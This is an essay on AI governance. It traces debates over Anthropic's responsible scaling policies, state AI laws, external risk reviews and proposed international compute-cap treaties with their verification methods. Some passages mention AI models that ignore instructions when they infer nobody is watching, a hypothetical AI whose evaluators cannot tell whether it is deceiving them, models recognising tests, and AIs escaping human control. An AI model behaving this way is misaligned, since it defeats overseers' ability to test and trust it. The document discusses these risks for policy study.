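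Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model posed little risk of helping people produce chemical or biological weapons. These safeguards are the best evidence for the policy's defenders. Holden Karnofsky, who had answered Wasil in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that without something very like an RSP, the company would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with such weapons. He explained that the work involved many teams with other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared public target. Karnofsky had helped create the policy he was describing, but the safeguards exist, and they go beyond the "trust us" that Wasil saw in 2023.

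The critics were right about ASL-4. Anthropic had promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model, a promise Oliver Habryka called an IOU. It dropped that promise less than two months before applying ASL-3 safeguards, saying that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. It did name some higher thresholds, such as substantial help to a state's weapons programme, but gave little detail on the safeguards they would require. In version 3.0 of its policy, it stopped listing safeguards for future levels because it had found such lists "overly rigid". The policy now in effect followed Evan Hubinger's 2023 argument that any early definition would be a bad one.

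### Version 3.0 and the commitment to pause

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 split the policy into two parts. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The second recommends what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace.

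Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The policy does not require a delay in the more likely case, where some rivals are close behind and careless.

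Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. He thought the higher safety levels would have required Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed thieves. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing that protection within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have it ready without a pause that might last for years. He also said the people assessing risk were under enormous pressure to find that a model was below the threshold, because they knew that a different finding could stop the company. He had felt that pressure himself, though he did not think they had made unreasonable decisions.

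Karnofsky's third argument was about what he called the grey zone, a long period in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months after it applied ASL-3 safeguards, even after a large randomised trial. Karnofsky concluded that a company pausing alone in the grey zone would look deluded and help its rivals. But the burden of proof matters most in this zone. Under the rule Wasil proposed in April 2023, a developer that could not show safety would have to wait, and so would its rivals.

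Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. Habryka replied that Anthropic employees had told him so more than a dozen times. Another commenter cited Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* and doubted that Karnofsky's own position had been consistent. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) treated the change as a question of trust, including whether Anthropic had benefited from promises it later abandoned. Anthropic had, however, always reserved the right to revise the policy, and version 1.0 had an exception for reckless rivals. Still, Karnofsky's concession supports Wasil's 2023 complaint that the publicity made RSPs sound stronger than they were. Wasil's charge that companies could break their promises if a rival might win was unfair to version 1.0, but it is much closer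 to describing version 3.0.

Version 3.0 also made Anthropic's reasoning easier to inspect. If the company goes ahead with high-risk models partly because of what its competitors are doing, it has to explain the comparison publicly, and its board has to approve. The policy also recommends that developers across the industry argue that their systems are safe and that third parties decide whether those arguments are good enough, which is close to what Wasil had asked for. Karnofsky compared these recommendations to drug regulation, an example Wasil had also used.

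The new arrangement was first seriously tested in November 2026. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that is met when the pace of AI progress doubles, or is expected to, and AI's own research plausibly explains the doubling. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double the pace. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported that Anthropic said in a 10 November filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. According to Karnofsky, a similar finding under the old policy would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally. His supporters can point out that Anthropic was willing to announce the finding once it no longer had that consequence. However, the announcement was part of a share prospectus, where companies have legal reasons to be frank.

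On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called the company's steps voluntary and presented them as a demonstration of the laws he wanted. He still thought that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable".

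Anthropic publicly paused the release of its next AI model, a step many people in 2023 thought unrealistic for a leading company, but Amodei did not present the pause as something the company's policy required. The company's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). A delay of several weeks is too short to refute Karnofsky's warning about unilateral pauses.

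### What lawmakers took from the companies

Wasil had feared that governments would build on company policies and go no further, and governments did build on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes such policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. In it, they must explain how they test for catastrophic risk, which thresholds they use, how they choose safeguards and how they protect unreleased models from theft. They must also justify major changes to the framework and report serious incidents to the state, and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act is largely similar. Under both laws, companies still choose their own thresholds and safeguards.

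The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and must not proceed with a model that exceeds that level. They must also give the EU's AI Office their framework and a report on each model.

These rules add legal force and outside scrutiny to what had been promises, but the American laws set few safety standards of their own. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from giving up its general commitment to pause almost two months after the law took effect. Anthropic handles the law's requirements in separate compliance documents.

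Hubinger predicted in 2023 that voluntary commitments would lead to regulation, and he was right about that. Wasil predicted that the regulation would be weak, and so far he has also been right in the United States. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that having an RSP-like policy was a large part of what the most promising laws required, and that no law had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause under specified conditions.

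Showing that RSPs caused the weakness is much harder. Karnofsky blames a lack of political will, and thinks lawmakers find it far easier to require what companies already do. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that it singled out models by size and cost, and did not argue that company policies were already enough. In his November essay, Amodei asked for compulsory audits and legal limits on the speed of AI progress, which is also evidence against the idea that voluntary policies satisfy the demand for law. Wasil's claim needs a case in which officials rejected a stronger measure because companies had RSPs, and neither the veto nor the new laws provide one.

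### Outside checks on Anthropic's evidence

Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, argues that the models it covers are "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. In 2023, simeon_c had objected to using such wording without a number. Anthropic also acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

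The policy also requires Anthropic to obtain an outside review whenever a report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. It comments publicly on whether the report contains enough information, how strong the reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees, and whether anything removed from the public version matters to those disagreements.

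METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, examined what the August report said about the danger that AI might automate AI research. METR, which had originally proposed RSPs, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the early warning threshold by then. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but still maintained that its newest model had not reached it.

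The review gives some support to Wasil's 2023 view that tests were not yet good enough for companies to rely on as heavily as they did. METR had extensive private information and could still conclude only that it was plausible the models had crossed the threshold. The review also shows that the policies had improved, because Anthropic shared that information and METR published its disagreement. Wasil had wanted a government or a government-approved body to conduct such reviews, with the power to refuse permission. METR can only publish its opinion, and for this review Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information, though METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed any.

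## Government intervention and an international cap on computing power

Wasil wanted more from governments than a reviewer with the power to refuse permission. In his October 2023 comments on company policies, he listed a licensing system for advanced AI, a federal agency to monitor risks and hold emergency powers, monitoring of AI hardware, and a "kill switch". He also listed a moratorium and a global compute cap, which is a legal ban on training AI models with more than a set amount of computation. He thought the world might need to pause AI development for decades.

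Wasil listed these measures in forum comments, with little explanation of how they would work. He addressed the details elsewhere, first at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and later in a draft treaty and several papers.

### Licensing and emergency powers

In spring 2023, Wasil helped the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) write a response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, one of more than 1,400 the agency received. The response supported licensing, and CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #12* explained the licensing proposals then in circulation. Only a handful of the most advanced systems, such as GPT-4, would need a licence, so startups and open-source developers would probably be unaffected. Before training such a model, a company might have to protect it against theft and prepare for incidents. After training, it might have to demonstrate that the model was safe, as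 drug companies must for new drugs. CAIS hoped licensing would reduce the pressure on companies to race ahead and cut corners.

Readers had raised the difficulty of deciding what kind of demonstration would meet Wasil's burden of proof, and the newsletter did not resolve it. *Affirmative safety*, a paper he wrote with five co-authors, gave a fuller answer. A regulator would list the risks and set a maximum probability for each. The paper's illustrative limits were 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. The developer would then use evidence from the model's behaviour, internal workings and training to argue that the risks were within the limits.

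One proposed test shows how demanding this would be. Testers would give the developer perhaps a hundred models whose outputs were identical on the chosen inputs. Some would have learned to ignore instructions when they inferred that nobody was paying attention, and the developer would have to identify them by examining the models' internal reasoning. According to the paper, research on models' internal mechanisms had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case. The paper's numbers made Wasil's standard clearer, but nobody could yet show that a frontier model met it.

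He developed the idea of emergency powers in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which describes three hypothetical crises. In one, a company's AI assistant has already doubled or tripled the speed of its research, and a new version raises the speedup to tenfold. Evaluators cannot tell whether the new system is deceiving them. The company uses it anyway, fearing a less careful rival, and the few alarmed employees do not know whom to contact in government. The other two involve a foreign actor stealing a model's weights and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

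Several of the paper's ten recommendations address the employees' problem. Officials would regularly interview staff at AI companies, run a hotline answered by specialists, and station inspectors inside the companies, as in the nuclear industry. A new emergency unit would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. None of the recommendations would let this unit halt a training run, so it would be weaker than the agency Wasil asked for in 2023.

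### The draft treaty

In November 2023 Wasil posted a draft treaty he had worked on with Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture. The paper containing it, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), borrowed some principles from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Sources differ on who wrote the proposal. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) credits Miotti and Wasil, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) still cited the paper under both names in July 2026. A September 2025 copy of the paper names only Miotti. Its articles match those Wasil posted, including a misprint of "FLIP" for "FLOP".

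A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number used measures the size of a training run. Under the treaty, countries would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, a limit called the Moratorium Threshold. Developers of systems trained with between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they were following rules on matters such as security and outside audits. Countries would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much computation they took.

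The ban covered possessing and using these systems as well as developing them. By 2024 the most powerful systems had used about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit, so the ban, read literally, would have outlawed models that people were already using. The treaty also defined FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do much of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which the definition might not count.

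Most of the other articles committed countries to build something or to negotiate:

- **Emergency plans.** Each country would develop and regularly test a plan to stop a training run before or immediately after it crossed the limit, or to cut off access to a dangerous model.
- **Enforcement.** Countries would report large concentrations of advanced hardware and negotiate to create an international agency. The agency would check compliance, study how to control powerful AI, and adjust the limits. It could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.
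- **Warnings.** National leaders would have a hotline, developers would have a separate channel for reporting threats, and whistleblowers would have legal protection.
- **Arms race.** Countries would negotiate in good faith to end any AI arms race and prevent future ones.

The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it. It set no penalty for breaking the rules, and a country could withdraw with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

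On LessWrong, one reader pointed out that the treaty never defined "large concentrations" of hardware. This was a serious objection, because a country cannot report its clusters properly without knowing which ones count. The reader also asked what negotiating against an arms race would involve, and wondered whether a promise to share AI's benefits globally would put some countries off. Wasil had invited others to strengthen the text and describe the compute limits in more detail.

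Another commenter objected to letting an international body build AI systems above the compute cap, arguing that it makes no difference who tries if nobody knows how to build them safely. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from the previous month, proposed that the United States and Britain adopt national compute caps first, and that an international body called MAGIC then enforce a global cap. *International Agreements on AI Safety* attributes a version of this plan to Miotti and Wasil, with MAGIC developing models above 10^24 FLOP. The treaty contains no such exemption, but it does let the agency lift the ban, so its members would eventually face the same question of whether anyone can build such systems safely.

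### Why computation is an imperfect measure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, gave the main argument for FLOP limits in a 2025 post. MIRI would have preferred to limit AI models' capabilities, but nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late. Regulators can set and enforce a limit on computation in advance.

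However, the amount of computation used to train a model is only a limited guide to its danger. Researchers can predict how much a larger training run will reduce a model's errors on a standard measure, but not which dangerous abilities will appear. These predictions also assume fixed algorithms and data, and both have been improving quickly. MIRI cited an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year, and thought more recent data showed a faster decline.

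At the threefold rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in November 2026 would achieve what took 27 times as much computation when the treaty appeared, which is more than the most powerful systems of 2024 used. To account for such gains, the draft treaty required countries to review its main limit every year, but a single invention can make the limit outdated between reviews. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A limit on training also doesn't cover the computation a model uses when answering questions, which can improve its results too.

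### The 2025 proposal

Two years after the draft treaty, MIRI researchers published a much more detailed agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It kept the upper limit of 10^24 FLOP but changed most of the rules around that limit.

| | Draft treaty, 2023 | MIRI agreement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
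| Ban | Developing, possessing or using systems above 10^24 FLOP | New training runs above 10^24 FLOP |
| Regulated range | 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP; developers must show safeguards | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP; authorities approve and monitor each run |
| Hardware | Countries report "large concentrations" | Clusters larger than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Better algorithms | Annual review of the main limit | Ban on research that advances towards superintelligence |
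| Who runs it | An agency still to be negotiated | A council led at first by the United States and China |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is 400 times the level at which MIRI's monitoring starts and four times the level at which its ban starts. MIRI calculated that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same speed per chip, 1,000 H100s would pass the monitoring level in under three hours and the ban level on the twelfth day, and would finish a run the size of R1's in about 47 days. MIRI's agreement would prohibit such a run but let people keep using R1. The 2023 treaty would have banned possession of R1, which anyone can download.

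MIRI's figure of 16 chips also answers the reader's question about what counts as a large concentration. But the limit is hard to enforce, and MIRI admitted that clusters that small probably could not be monitored reliably. One commenter thought it possible that someone could build superintelligence with only 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about 27 hours, and argued that no plan should depend on a limit that low. If the commenter is right, no compute cap could prevent superintelligence. MIRI's defence is to restrict research so that nobody discovers how to build it with so little compute, and it called its upper limit a gamble.

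Another commenter noted that the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and California's SB 53 uses 10^26, so regulators might regard a limit of 10^24 as outside the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians and the public consider open to discussion. Someone replying on MIRI's behalf agreed that political feasibility had probably shaped the existing thresholds more than safety analysis had. The comparison is slightly unfair to MIRI, because the European and Californian thresholds trigger legal duties, whereas MIRI's upper limit is a ban.

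Scher and colleagues accepted that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI, end the United States' lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They thought even a 10% chance of human extinction justified accepting these drawbacks. They acknowledged that the political will for the agreement did not exist, and proposed to start with smaller steps such as transparency measures.

### Political support and concrete plans

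In spring 2023, Wasil had argued with Richard Ngo in comments on *AGI safety career advice* (Ngo, 2023) about whether advocates should build political support before their plans were ready. Ngo thought the main shortage was of good, concrete proposals, and that public support would grow anyway as companies released more powerful AI. Wasil thought proposals and support were both in short supply, but he was more excited about raising awareness and winning political support, partly because so few people were doing it. He set out four levels of concreteness.

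| Level | What advocates have | Wasil's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. None | A goal | Avoid building unaligned AGI |
| 2. Low | A goal and vague ideas for reaching it | Evals and compute monitoring, or perhaps a domestic ban and a single international project |
| 3. Medium | High-level proposals | Licences above a threshold that is still under discussion |
| 4. High | Proposals that people can debate in detail | Licences above a stated number of FLOP, with draft application forms |

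Wasil thought advocates could discuss implementation before reaching the third or fourth level. He wrote that many laws and executive orders start at about the second level and leave an agency to work out the rest. He was confident that the US government would find a way to monitor computing power if it really wanted to. He also expected that winning support would bring in people with more experience writing policy.

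The other side could point to the open letter of March 2023, which had called for a six-month pause. They argued that advances in AI had created much political will without advocates having to build it, yet the best proposal anyone could make was deeply flawed. Wasil answered that a lack of relationships with the right people had been just as much of a problem. Staffers he met in Congress soon kept asking him for draft legislation, which gave Ngo's view some support.

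The compute cap in Wasil's treaty was at the fourth level of his own scale because it gave exact numbers. The enforcement agency was closer to the second level, since countries promised only to negotiate about it. By June 2024 he was asking supporters of international coordination for concrete plans for the institutions they wanted. This brought him closer to Ngo, though it was more a change of emphasis than a reversal, because he had already wanted more work on both in 2023.

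### Checking that countries comply

The hardest part of such a plan is verifying that countries comply. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), Wasil and three co-authors described ten ways to detect secret data centres or training runs above an agreed limit, and sorted them by whose cooperation each one needs.

A country can use five of the methods without its rival's permission: satellite and other remote imaging, information from whistleblowers, monitoring of electricity use, customs records, and tracking of large payments. Three more require the rival to admit inspectors to its data centres, chip factories or AI companies. The last two require rules under which chips would report either their location or any unauthorised use.

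The paper also described how a country might cheat. It could put a data centre underground and pump the heat into a large body of water, place one inside a power plant, or buy chips through shell companies. The authors hoped that combining methods would cover the gaps in each. But finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are calculating. Energy readings give a rough estimate of total computation and may catch only large violations, and inspectors would probably need chips that keep activity logs. Such hardware methods would help most with a compute cap but were the least proven.

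Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, reached a similar conclusion in more detail. They thought countries could eventually build six largely independent layers of checks. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work could start with little preparation, but countries could probably evade the checks that rely on chips or attached devices until research had advanced a lot. The paper considered only projects using thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap in both the draft treaty and MIRI's agreement, so enforcing either cap would be harder than the task RAND studied.

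Wasil's other 2024 paper on institutions, *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), looked at how five security agreements had worked. They covered nuclear energy, US and Russian nuclear arsenals, chemical weapons, biological weapons, and exports of arms and sensitive technology. The paper's first lesson was that verification is essential. The Biological Weapons Convention had no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it.

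The other lessons were about keeping countries in an agreement. Leading powers expect more influence, so 13 of the 35 seats on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. Inspections have to protect commercial and state secrets, and the rules have to be updated as technology changes. Agreements can also attract members by sharing benefits, as the IAEA does with peaceful nuclear energy. This partly answers the reader who feared that benefit-sharing would discourage countries from signing the AI treaty.

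The same cases show that the treaty would be hard to enforce even with better inspections. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot punish anyone, and the draft treaty also sends reports of suspected dangerous AI to the Council. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for a compute cap, can each veto the Council's decisions.

Wasil's public writing on licensing, compute caps and verification appears to stop in 2024, so it is unclear whether he still holds these views. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel resembles the hotline in the 2023 treaty. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms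 race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.
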